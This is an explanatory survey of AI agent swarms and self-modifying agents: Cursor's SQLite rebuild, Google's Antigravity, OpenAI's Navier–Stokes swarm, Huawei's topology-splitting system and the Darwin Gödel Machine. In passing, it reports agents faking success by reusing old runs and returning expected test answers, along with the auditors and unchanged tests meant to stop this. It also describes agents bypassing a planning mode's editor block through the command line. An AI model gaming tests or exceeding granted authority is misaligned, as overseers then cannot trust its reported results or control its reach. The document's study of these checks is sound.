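In July 2026 Cursor compared this older swarm with a redesigned one by having both rebuild SQLite, a database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents received the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*).

Cursor scored the results with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers. The score is the share of queries that the new database answers correctly. The agents did not know the test suite existed, so they could not write code just to pass it. Cursor's researchers checked the code for shortcuts afterwards.

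Cursor tried four combinations of models. The costs in the table are for the new swarm and come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |

After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new swarm scored higher with every combination of models. All four of its runs later reached 100%. The old swarm also reached 100% with Fable 5 as planner, and it reached 97% with Opus 4.8.

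The scores at four hours depend partly on the order in which the agents did the work. Some runs built broad foundations and scored low for hours before improving suddenly, while others finished one area early and then levelled off. The old and new swarms differ more clearly in the size of the finished program. With Fable 5 as planner, the old swarm's database engine had 64,305 lines of code and the new swarm's had 9,908. With Opus 4.8, the figures were 19,013 and 4,645.

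Much of the cost saving came from using cheaper workers. Workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run but only $411 in the Opus run, where they ran on Composer. The Decoder attributes this difference almost entirely to Composer's lower price. However, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total, while the Opus run used 2.6 billion. Since workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, the GPT-5.5 workers must have used at least about 3.9 times as many tokens as the Composer workers.

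Using a planner with a higher price per token did not reduce the total cost. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 but planned with far fewer tokens, so its planning cost slightly less. However, its workers used several times as many tokens as those in the Opus run.

### Planners that build the same thing twice

Suppose the planner for storage and the planner for queries both need a way to represent dates. Without information about each other's work, one may choose text and the other numbers, leaving the program with two incompatible date formats. Lin calls this split-brain design. The new swarm's instructions require planners to make design decisions before delegating and to ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question.

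With Grok 4.5, the old swarm divided the program into 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL. The new swarm settled on nine packages early and never added another. This fits Lin's explanation, but the remedy still depends on a planner detecting that two branches face the same question. For example, a planner that assigns "storage" and "queries" to different branches may not detect that both involve dates.

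Planners that know about each other can also disagree and repeatedly reverse each other's changes. Better software for merging files does not help, because the planners are trying to build different programs. In the new swarm, agents record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to it. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks these references automatically but cannot check that the code follows the decision.

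### Conflicting edits and files that grow too large

Even agents that agree on a design can edit the same lines. In January, Lin thought workers could resolve such conflicts themselves, which was one reason for removing the integrator. By July he had concluded they were bad at it. A worker would have to stop and understand what the other agent was trying to do, but in practice it either overwrote the other agent's change or gave up its own.

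The database company Chroma had the same problem with agents that write a shared wiki. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes an early version that used Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code. In seven of the eight cases where an agent dropped an edit, it gave up because of repeated conflicts or because the page had changed since the agent read it. In the other case, the agent correctly decided that its edit was unnecessary. Retrying is slow because an agent may have to repeat several minutes of reading and reasoning, whereas an ordinary database can retry a failed change in milliseconds.

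Cursor now has a neutral agent resolve each conflict, whereas AgentSpawn leaves the hardest conflicts to the parent agent. The neutral agent resembles the old integrator, but it intervenes only when edits collide, so it does not hold up other changes.

Chroma chose locks, which had failed in Cursor's first design. Chroma's software locks each wiki page separately when an agent first reads it. If two agents could block each other indefinitely, the system interrupts the one with the newer batch of work but keeps that agent's finished edits. This suits a wiki because a partial update is often still useful, whereas a partial change to a program may stop it from running.

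Conflicts also become more frequent when many agents edit the same file. Each may add only a few lines, and none is responsible for keeping the file short. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file, which accumulated 7,771 conflicts, about a ninth of the total. The most contested file in the new run had 47. In the new swarm, a worker can flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks further changes to it while another agent divides it into smaller files. Later edits are spread across these files, so they are less likely to collide.

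### Designs that nobody revises

Agents are often too cautious about changing central parts of a program, even when those parts no longer suit it. Lin attributes this caution to the agents' experience working with people in existing code. A poor early decision can therefore remain while hundreds of agents build around it.

The new swarm allows an agent to break the program on purpose. It makes a small change outside its own area and leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then stops compiling, and each agent that encounters an error reads the comment and updates its own part.

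This works only for changes the compiler can detect. The switch from dollars to cents in the AgentSpawn example would still compile, so tests or reviewers have to catch such mistakes.

Cursor therefore also uses several kinds of reviewer. One sees everything the worker did, another only the result, and another only the code. Some run on different models, so they are less likely to miss the same problems. Lin suspects these reviews contributed a great deal to the quality of the new runs.

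Agents also keep a folder of lessons called the Field Guide, and every new agent automatically receives its index page. This lets an agent warn later agents about a surprising problem without passing on its whole conversation. A limit on the number of lines forces the agents to decide what is worth keeping. However, a wrong lesson could mislead every agent that starts later.

### Why commits do not measure progress

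The old Grok run made 68,000 commits in roughly two hours, before Cursor paused it because it was spiralling out of control.

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 970 |
| Conflicts | Over 70,000 in two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages | 54 | 9 |

The figure of 970 follows from Lin's statement that the old run committed about 70 times as fast. Judged by commits alone, the old swarm would look far more productive, yet the new one had passed 80% of the tests after four hours. Commits can add up without changing the program. For example, if one planner renames a function and another changes the name back, they have made two commits and the program is the same as before.

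The new swarm also made fewer commits, which may explain much of its drop in conflicts. The old run had slightly more than one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits, so it could have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. Fewer conflicts may also have led to fewer commits, because agents had less to repair, and these figures cannot show how much each affected the other.

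Lin writes that Cursor's new version control system, which replaced Git, can peak at around 1,000 commits per second. The new Grok run averaged about eight commits per minute, so the SQLite results do not show that the remedies work near the peak rate.

Lines of code have the same weakness as commits. In January, Cursor presented over a million lines as a sign of how much its agents could do, but in July it treated a smaller program as the better result. When the agents building the browser were told to implement web standards, they worked hard on features that hardly anyone uses. Even correct and original code can contribute little if the instructions set the wrong priorities.

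The hidden test suite is a better measure because it checks whether the database returns correct query results. But it doesn't account for code size, so programs of 9,908 and 64,305 lines can both score 100%. It also doesn't test whether the database is fast or whether its data would survive a crash.

### What the comparison cannot separate

Cursor tested its own products and reported eight runs, one for each combination of system and models. The large drop in conflicts seen with Grok is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a difference of a few points in the scores could be.

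Cursor also changed many things at once in the new swarm, including the prompts, the version control system, the handling of conflicts, the reviews and the Field Guide. It did not test the swarm with each change removed in turn, so it is unclear which ones helped. Most of the gain might come from a simple instruction that stopped planners from duplicating work, or from the reviews.

Cursor also didn't report a score for a single agent with the same budget. It ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "solo", but this seems to mean that one model filled both roles, since Lin calls the code from the Opus run the swarm's output. Cursor graded these runs only informally. It published the code from the solo Opus run, but outsiders can't use it to check the results of the main comparison, which covered four other combinations.

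The new swarm's success with every combination of models leaves out one model with which it failed badly. Cursor had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it because it kept sending the swarm into runaway spirals. There was no time to adjust the prompts, and Lin thought that adjusting them for only one model would be unfair. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, since Composer 2.5 is its own model, which Truell says is based on Kimi K2.5.

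The models may also have learned SQLite's public source code during training, even though they could not look it up. That would raise both swarms' scores, so it matters less for comparing them than for judging whether agents can build an unfamiliar program from its manual alone.

### Google's Antigravity: replacing agents and checking for cheating

Google's coding tool Antigravity used a smaller team with more specialised roles to build a basic operating system. Google (2026) reported in May that the run created 93 subagents from a single prompt, made 15,314 model calls and would have cost $916.92 at standard prices. The operating system could run a version of the game Doom but lacked many features of a modern one. Google did not compare the team with a single agent or a simpler swarm.

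An orchestrator divides the project into milestones, and other agents plan, write, review and test the code. To keep its context from filling up, the orchestrator hands over to a successor after creating a set number of subagents. It writes its state to files, starts the successor with the same goals and permissions, and shuts down. This resembles Quine's restart, except that a new agent takes over. The number of subagents is only a rough measure of context use, since ten long reports can take up more context than fifty short ones.

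Another agent, the Sentinel, removes and replaces subagents that get stuck. A scheduled check looks at when each subagent last updated its progress file. This catches an agent that has stopped, but not one that keeps writing useless updates. In a post on Google's developer forum, *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a user complained that the team had produced about 50 text files without meaningful progress on the requested changes. The ordinary version of Antigravity completed the same job. This is only one user's experience, but a check that measures activity could miss this kind of failure.

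Agents can also fake success. The agents finished the first complete operating system suspiciously fast because they had used conversations from earlier runs that Google had forgotten to delete. Google added safeguards and ran the project again. An auditor now looks for code that returns a test's expected answer without computing it, and the project can't finish until it passes a final audit.

Later versions tightened the checks. According to Cornelißen (2026), *Antigravity*'s `/teamwork` command, announced in November, gives each agent only the files and tools it needs. When a team moves a large program to new code, it starts each part only after that part's dependencies compile, and it uses the original tests unchanged, so agents cannot pass by rewriting them. Antigravity's separate `/swarm` command is closer to Cursor's first design. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, named agents divide a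 task and coordinate on a shared message board, but a verifier also checks their work.

### OpenAI's 10,000 agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a much larger swarm to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of around 10,000 agents running at once.

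OpenAI divided its agents into groups and let them communicate within each group. Some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Groups with opposite goals can work without harming each other here, because a failed proof does not damage another group's proof. In Cursor's swarm, however, two planners with opposite designs would have been changing the same program.

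People made the main changes to the swarm during the effort. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also switched the agents to a newer version of the model. Later, it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group that found the proof.

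The agents finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. They had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so most of their output was work done between messages. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify.

Neither the messages nor the tokens measure how close the agents were to a proof, but Lean provides a clear test of the final result. Cursor has no equivalent test for a whole program, because its tests cover only some of what a user might want. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group, and it changed the prompts, the model and the assignment of agents along the way, so it is unclear whether the problem needed 10,000 agents.

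## Autonomous Topology Mutation: testing a split before it takes effect

TacoMAS applies each change to its team immediately, and only a later edit can repair a bad one. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* describes a system, built by researchers at Toga Networks, a Huawei company in Israel, that tests a change before adopting it. The system monitors a working agent for signs of overload and proposes two specialists to replace it. It tries the specialists on real requests while the old agent continues to answer those requests. The specialists take over only if they do at least as well as the old agent.

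Autonomous Topology Mutation is meant for long-lived agents. An agent set up for research may start receiving requests to fix code, or inherit a session that contains passwords. Frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT keep the agents they started with, so an overloaded agent can only continue under the load or fail.

### Six signs of overload

At each update, or tick, the system measures six signals and takes their weighted sum as the agent's "Bottleneck Index".

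| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Queue depth: requests waiting for the agent | 0.20 |
| Tool errors: share of recent tool calls that failed | 0.20 |
| Role entropy: how evenly recent actions are spread over different kinds of work | 0.20 |
| Context thrash: how often the context needs reorganizing between turns | 0.15 |
| Retry loops: share of calls that repeat a tool right after an error | 0.15 |
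| Waiting: average time spent blocked on other agents | 0.10 |

Role entropy is the Shannon entropy of the agent's recent actions, a standard measure of how mixed a set is. If p_k is the share of actions in category k, then

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

An agent that only searches the web has one category with a share of 1, so H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that divides its actions equally among searching, running code, handling files and reasoning has four shares of ¼, so H = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2. With a weight of 0.20, role entropy adds 0 to the first agent's index and 0.40 to the second's. An agent with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of about 1.36.

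Autonomous Topology Mutation gives role entropy as much weight as queue depth and errors because role entropy is expected to rise before errors accumulate. But a mixture of roles is at most a warning sign, since many agents search, write and test without difficulty.

The signals also lack a common scale. If queue depth is the number of waiting requests, a queue of ten adds 2.0 to the index, five times as much as an even mixture of four roles adds. AgentSpawn's score has a similar weakness, because its result depends on how the designer rescales each measure.

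To test the index, the researchers constructed 100 records of overload and counted how often the trigger fired within eight ticks of the start. It fired in 97% of records with all six signals, and in 78% without role entropy. They call this the largest drop for any signal, but their breakdown by type of overload also averages 78% without queue depth, and 79% without tool errors or without context thrash. In most records the overload raised only one signal, so the trigger was bound to miss it when that signal was removed. The test doesn't show that an agent with a high index will do worse work, or how often the trigger fires for a healthy agent.

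### The threshold that rose with the load

The trigger fires when the index exceeds a threshold on three consecutive ticks. The system sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the agent's first 20 readings and then freezes it.

An earlier version kept recalculating the threshold from all readings so far. Suppose the index is 0.5 for 20 ticks, then jumps to 0.9 and stays there. By the third overloaded tick, three of the 23 readings are 0.9. That is more than 5%, so the threshold, which is the 95th percentile, is also 0.9. The index no longer exceeds it, and the trigger doesn't fire however long the overload lasts.

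The researchers found this error when they ran the whole process. After they froze the threshold, overload began at tick 38, the trigger fired at tick 41 and the new arrangement took over at tick 47.

Because of the freezing, if the first 20 ticks are unusually quiet, ordinary work will later look like overload, and if they are unusually busy, real overload may go undetected. Requiring three high readings in a row filters out isolated peaks. If readings were independent and each had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 attempts. But busy periods usually last several ticks, so false alarms will be more common than that. Kamboj's agents needed no warm-up because they compared the time their tasks required with the time available.

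### From one agent to three

Once the trigger fires, a single model call receives the agent's list of tools and its recent mix of actions, and proposes two child agents with no tools in common. For agent A from the online shop, a natural proposal would be the familiar split into C, with the code editor and test runner, and D, with web search and email.

The system then divides A's memory. Each item has a privacy level from 0 to 4, and a classifier decides which child needs it. Both children can receive an item at level 2 or below, but an item at level 3 or 4, such as a password or a bank account number, may go to at most one. The system drops items that neither child needs and must log the reason.

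The system then does a shadow run, a method borrowed from ordinary software. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes sending the same traffic to a program's current version and its possible replacement, returning only the current version's responses to users, and comparing the two. Here, A and the proposed pair both work on the next five tasks, and only A's answers reach the user. Another language model judges whether each answer succeeds. The system also records the median time and counts how often sensitive items are exposed.

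The pair passes if it succeeds at least as often as A and either runs faster or exposes fewer sensitive items. If the pair fails, the system discards it and waits before trying again. The shadow run roughly doubles the number of model calls for five tasks. If the system tries a split about once every 30 tasks, this adds about 17% to the total number of calls.

If the pair passes, the system creates a coordinator to distribute requests between C and D, and gives it A's identity and network address. The system redirects A's inbox to the coordinator, registers C and D as its subagents, and terminates A, so three agents replace one. The change is invisible to other agents, which can keep writing to the same address.

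### Three rules

The system's safety depends on three rules, which the researchers call invariants.

| Rule | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| No child has a tool or trust level that its parent lacked | A split gives an agent powers that nobody approved |
| Every memory item reaches a permitted child or appears in a log of dropped items | Knowledge disappears unnoticed, or copies of a secret multiply |
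| No split goes live before it has matched the old arrangement in a shadow run | A false alarm replaces a working agent with a worse arrangement |

The first rule is a form of permission inheritance that other designers also use. In *L3M* (2026), for example, each child receives only permissions that its parent also has.

### Most of the gain came from splitting at all

The researchers ran agents based on DeepSeek-V3 on three kinds of task: web research, fixing code, and summarizing sessions that contained passwords and other secrets. They compared four arrangements, running each one 60 times on each kind of task, for a total of 720 runs. The table gives the number of successes out of 60.

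| Arrangement | Research | Code | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 54 | 2 | 58 |
| Two agents, tools divided at random | 59 | 32 | 58 |
| Two agents, tools divided by the model | 59 | 37 | 60 |
| Two agents, tools divided by the model, memory divided too | 59 | 29 | 57 |

Successes on code tasks rose from 2 to 37, a result the researchers emphasize, but a random split reached 32. So 30 of the 35 additional successes required no intelligent choice of tools, and the other five could easily be due to chance. The version that also divided memory succeeded 29 times, three fewer than the random split, though that difference could also be due to chance.

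In the failed runs, the single agent tried to diagnose the bug and write the repair at the same time, kept calling a tool that had failed, and filled its context with error messages. A split may have helped by avoiding these problems. One agent might also avoid them by diagnosing first, clearing its context and then writing the repair, much as Quine's agents restart themselves with notes, but the researchers didn't test this.

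The comparison with the single agent also changed two things at once, because every two-agent arrangement had a filter that blanks out sensitive text before the model reads it, and the single agent had none. On security tasks, exposures of sensitive items fell from two per task with the single agent to zero in every two-agent arrangement, including the random one. The researchers attribute this to the filter, so a single agent with the same filter would probably have done as well.

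The search and code execution tools were simulated too. They returned fixed outputs calculated from the input, with failures added at a set rate, so the agents' repairs never ran. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves because they needed work on which a single agent would visibly fail. The gain on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often a split would help in ordinary use.

Another experiment used five Python files, each with one bug and real tests. The single agent and the split agents both succeeded in all 15 trials, but the split agents took longer, averaging 2.7 seconds compared with 1.4. Under the system's rules, these results would justify a split only if it reduced the exposure of sensitive items. The bugs were easy, so splitting might still help with harder ones.

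All 720 runs started with the arrangement already in place, so they tested neither the trigger nor the shadow run. Apart from the one run that revealed the threshold error, live triggering was tested only in a simulator, where a formula makes success depend on role entropy. Success on simulated code tasks rose from 45% to 68% after a split, but the formula largely guarantees an improvement when agents become more specialized. The trigger fired in 25% of the code runs, compared with 45% for research and 55% for security, even though code was the only kind of task that clearly benefited from a split in the main results.

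### A child can have fewer tools and still too much power

The printed algorithm enforces only part of the first rule. It checks that the children's tools all belonged to the parent, but it doesn't check the children's trust levels or whether each of the parent's tools went to a child. A proposal that left out A's email tool would pass, and the shadow run would reveal the omission only if one of the five tasks required that tool.

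A list of tools also doesn't show everything an agent can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding tools to find which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, their agents could bring about. One of the tools, OpenCode, has a planning mode that blocks the built-in file editor but not the command line. Its agents could bring about the same 537 outcomes in this mode as in the building mode, which doesn't block the editor. Similarly, if C's test runner executes any code C writes, C may be able to reach the web without the search tool.

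Chen and colleagues also distinguish between replicating authority, where a new agent can do alone what its parent could do alone, and separating it, where two agents have to act together. The subagents they studied in Codex and OpenCode had as much authority as the main agent. Huawei's first rule would allow this, because a full copy of the parent's tools is still within the limit. The additional requirement that the two children share no tools is stricter and can separate authority, provided that one child's tools can't do the work of the other's.

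A check that compares only tool names would miss restrictions within a tool. A could email only the payment company, but the check would accept a D that can email anyone. *DelegateGuard* (2026) limits a child's purpose, the kinds of data it can use, the operations it can perform and the destinations it can send to. It also reduces how many further levels of delegation are possible. If a parent may send results only to the user and internal systems, it cannot create a child that sends them to an outside web address. Applied to D, this rule would allow email only to the payment company.

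### A secret that both children need

Suppose A's memory includes a level 4 item, the access key for connecting programs to the payment company. C needs it to test the checkout page, and D needs it to log in to the company's support system. According to the main text of *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, such an item may go to at most one child even if both need it, so either C or D could receive it.

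The printed algorithm instead gives the access key to neither child. It copies an item to both children if both need it and its level is 2 or below, and it gives an item to one child if only that child needs it. It drops everything else, with the comment that no child needs the item. Both children need the access key, but its level is above 2, so the algorithm drops it, and a log based on that comment would record the wrong reason.

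This may be only a mistake in the printed version, but it shows a limit of the second rule. The rule only requires the system to record a loss, so dropping the key would comply. The shadow run could catch the missing key if one of the five tasks required it. After the shadow run, the system terminates A, and the paper describes no archive from which C or D could recover the item.

Giving the key to D alone causes a different problem, because C may then ask D for it. Dividing memory controls what each child knows at the start, but not what the children later send to each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks in 1,000 scenarios involving private data. Final answers leaked data in 27.2% of multi-agent runs, compared with 43.2% of single-agent runs. But messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8% of cases, so checking only the final answers would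 have missed many violations.

Such leaks don't require an attack. In Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, the larger arrangements added agents that weren't allowed to see a protected item. Disclosure to these new recipients rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%, although the overall leakage rate barely changed. A coordinator is also a new recipient, and it may see messages between callers and both children.

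One remedy is to keep sensitivity labels attached to messages as they pass between agents. The runtime system in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) does this, so an agent cannot make a secret less restricted by passing it through another agent. The Huawei system's filter looks for text patterns instead, and the researchers acknowledge that it misses some phrasings. The reported figure of zero exposures on security tasks counts only exposures that those patterns can detect.

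Better detection would help most, because 95.5% of the disclosures that Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter failed to prevent were items its detector had missed. The filter considers who will receive each item, and it preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, while blanking out every detected item preserved only 20.5%. The Huawei security tasks couldn't measure this loss of permitted disclosures, because they required a summary with the secrets removed. An agent that has to use the access key would fail if the filter hid it.

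On research tasks, dividing the memory between the children did reduce the exposure of sensitive items, but only to the level of the unfiltered single agent. That agent exposed an average of 0.5 items per task. Splitting it without dividing its memory doubled the average to 1.0, because both children had copies of the memory, and dividing the memory brought it back to 0.5.

### Five tasks are too few to detect a small decline

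The third rule is only as reliable as the shadow run. Suppose the old arrangement succeeds on 60% of tasks and the new one on 50%, with independent outcomes. The new arrangement passes the success check if it gets at least as many of the five tasks right as the old one. Adding the probabilities of all the score pairs that meet this condition gives 49.6%, so the worse arrangement passes about half the time.

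| True success rate of the new arrangement (old: 60%) | Chance of passing the success check |
|---|---|
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 75% |

The new arrangement must also be faster or expose fewer sensitive items. This requirement will stop some bad splits, but a worse arrangement can easily be faster, for example if it gives up sooner. The test also rejects a quarter of the arrangements that are ten points better.

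Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the index stays high and the system tries three equally poor splits in a row, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes the success check. The waiting periods between attempts delay this but don't make it less likely.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, give a formula for the number of tasks needed when an old and a new version work on the same inputs:

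n ≥ (z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

Here δ is the difference in success rates and ψ is the share of tasks on which only one version succeeds. The values z_α and z_β depend on how much risk of error is acceptable. In the example, δ is 0.1 and ψ is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. The system needs about 307 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the versions usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, so that ψ is 0.2, about 122 tasks are enough.

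Running two arrangements for 300 tasks may cost more than the split saves, but large differences need much less evidence. A rise from 3% to 62%, as in the code experiment, would pass the five-task success check more than 99% of the time. The system could therefore use a sequential test, as in *AgentAssay* (2026), and end the shadow run as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### Shadow agents can still act on the world

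Withholding the new arrangement's answers is enough to protect users if the agents only write text. But agents also call tools, and during a shadow run both A and D might email the payment company about the same complaint. The Huawei researchers avoided this problem in their main experiments by simulating the tools, but they don't explain how the system would isolate real tool calls. It could block them or replace them with simulated ones, but this would make the test less realistic. It can't always undo real calls afterwards, and Zhang doesn't claim that *Agent libOS* can reverse effects outside the system either.

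Some evidence suggests that shadow runs find faults that other tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to the skills of simulated robots. Of the faults they detected before activation, 60% appeared in isolated tests and the other 40% only in shadow runs. For example, some skills retried actions too often, but only under the timing of live operation.

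Testing every change first can also make results worse. Sadeghian and colleagues simulated prediction models that need retraining as their data change. When retraining took few resources, removing the trial stage, and with it the ability to return to the old model, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. Delaying a useful update did more harm there than occasionally accepting a bad one. This reasoning doesn't carry over to splitting an agent that has access to payments, since one bad action may be costly.

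### Nothing to return to after the switch

If the pair passes, the coordinator immediately sends it all later requests. Software teams often add an intermediate step called a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes exposing a new version to a small share of live traffic first, so that a fault affects fewer users. The coordinator could do the same by sending one request in ten to C and D and the rest to A.

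The system can easily discard a proposed pair before it has served any users, because A is still running. Reversing the split after the switch would require keeping A, but the system terminates it and has no described procedure for restoring it. If C and D later fail on an unusual request, the system would have to merge them or start a new agent, with whatever memory survived the split.

In the robot study, Qin and colleagues kept monitoring upgrades after activation and could roll back to the previous version. When they introduced faults such as sensor noise, about 80% of these rollbacks restored safe operation. They estimated that 10.4% of activated upgrades would lead to unsafe behavior without continued monitoring, 6.2% without shadow runs, and none with the full procedure. These estimates come from recalculating recorded runs, but they suggest that monitoring after a change matters at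 least as much as testing before it.

The waiting period after a failure could also depend on what caused the failure. The Huawei system starts the same timer whether the model proposed an invalid division of tools or the new pair did badly in the shadow run. An invalid proposal might need only another model call, while a failed shadow run is a reason to wait for the workload to change. Sadeghian and colleagues constructed a case in which corrupted data caused a rollback shortly before a real change in the data. In all 30 runs, a fixed waiting period still barred the system from retraining when the change arrived, but the system could retrain in time if the waiting period ended as soon as the data were clean again.

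## The Darwin Gödel Machine and L3M: agents that change their own code

Autonomous Topology Mutation tests a new division of tools and memory but does not change the program that runs the agents. A self-modifying agent edits that program, which sets its instructions, defines its tools and controls how it works through a task. The language model itself usually stays fixed. A bad edit can leave an agent unable to work, and every later copy inherits the fault, so these systems need a way to check an edit before building on it.

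### From proof to testing

The strictest check on a self-rewrite is a mathematical proof that it would be useful. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, first issued in 2003, proposes a program that contains a formal description of its hardware, its own code and its goal. The program rewrites itself only after a part called the proof searcher finds such a proof. The proof must also show that searching longer for a different rewrite would not be better, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. According to his later overview, *2006* (2007), a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

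Nobody can write such a proof for a language model agent. Whether a new search tool helps depends on how the model uses it, which cannot be derived from any known axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks. A test gives much weaker assurance, because a good result may be luck or hold only for the tasks tested.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

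The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, starts with one coding agent that has a command line and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log, usually from a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
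4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents get a longer test of 200 tasks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is an agent's score and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

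After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change to the code let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best.

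Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the last two versions cost around $10,000 each for the same number of rounds. The full system probably cost more partly because more of its agents worked, and working agents go through longer tests. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run. Three runs on Polyglot were fairly consistent, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

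### How a weaker agent can lead to a better one

An edit that is only half of a useful change may lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent gains a tool for editing single lines but is still instructed to rewrite whole files. It mixes the two methods, and its score falls from 30% to 27%. A system that keeps only the best agent would discard the tool. If the weaker agent stays in the archive, a later edit can correct the instructions and raise the score to 38%.

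Similarly, the ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored lower than their own parents. In the table, always editing the best agent lowered the score by about ten points. But that approach worked well for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which promotes its best version each time and went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The two systems used different tasks, so their final scores don't show which approach is better.

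The archive may matter more than the quality of the edits. If each edit fixed the cause of the failure in the log, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this using the public DGM logs, where the system had chosen the failures at random. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The test had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point advantage, so any targeted benefit was probably small.

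A typical edit in the SWE-bench run repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. A simulation by He then used edits whose average effect was zero but whose effects varied as much as those of the real edits. With DGM's rules for choosing parents, the best simulated agent had a median score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection among good and bad edits is therefore enough to explain the rise, but the simulation doesn't rule out other explanations because He took the amount of variation from the same runs.

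Zhang and colleagues expected better coding agents to make better edits too, so that progress would build on itself, but there was no sign of this. Self-editing did give the system more working agents to choose from. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. The first agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of its run to 23% in the second, as the code it had to edit became less like its own.

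An edit can also fix the failure it targets but lower overall performance. In another experiment by He, a small model revised its own instructions after seeing one question it had failed and the correct answer. The revised agent answered that question correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other questions it had previously failed, but its overall score fell by 19 points on average. In more than half of the new errors, the agent ran out of space or didn't give its answer in the required form. The model had often rewritten the line that controlled length and format. In a second study, where the model couldn't edit that line, the average loss was one point at most. The studies differed in other ways too, but the result is a good reason to prevent agents from editing instructions that every task depends on.

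### Copying between tests and forking within a run

A DGM child inherits its parent's code but not its conversation. The system copies the parent after the parent has finished its tests, and the child starts each new task with an empty context, so this is not a fork in the sense used so far. A broken child therefore doesn't interrupt any work, but a child also can't continue a half-finished repair.

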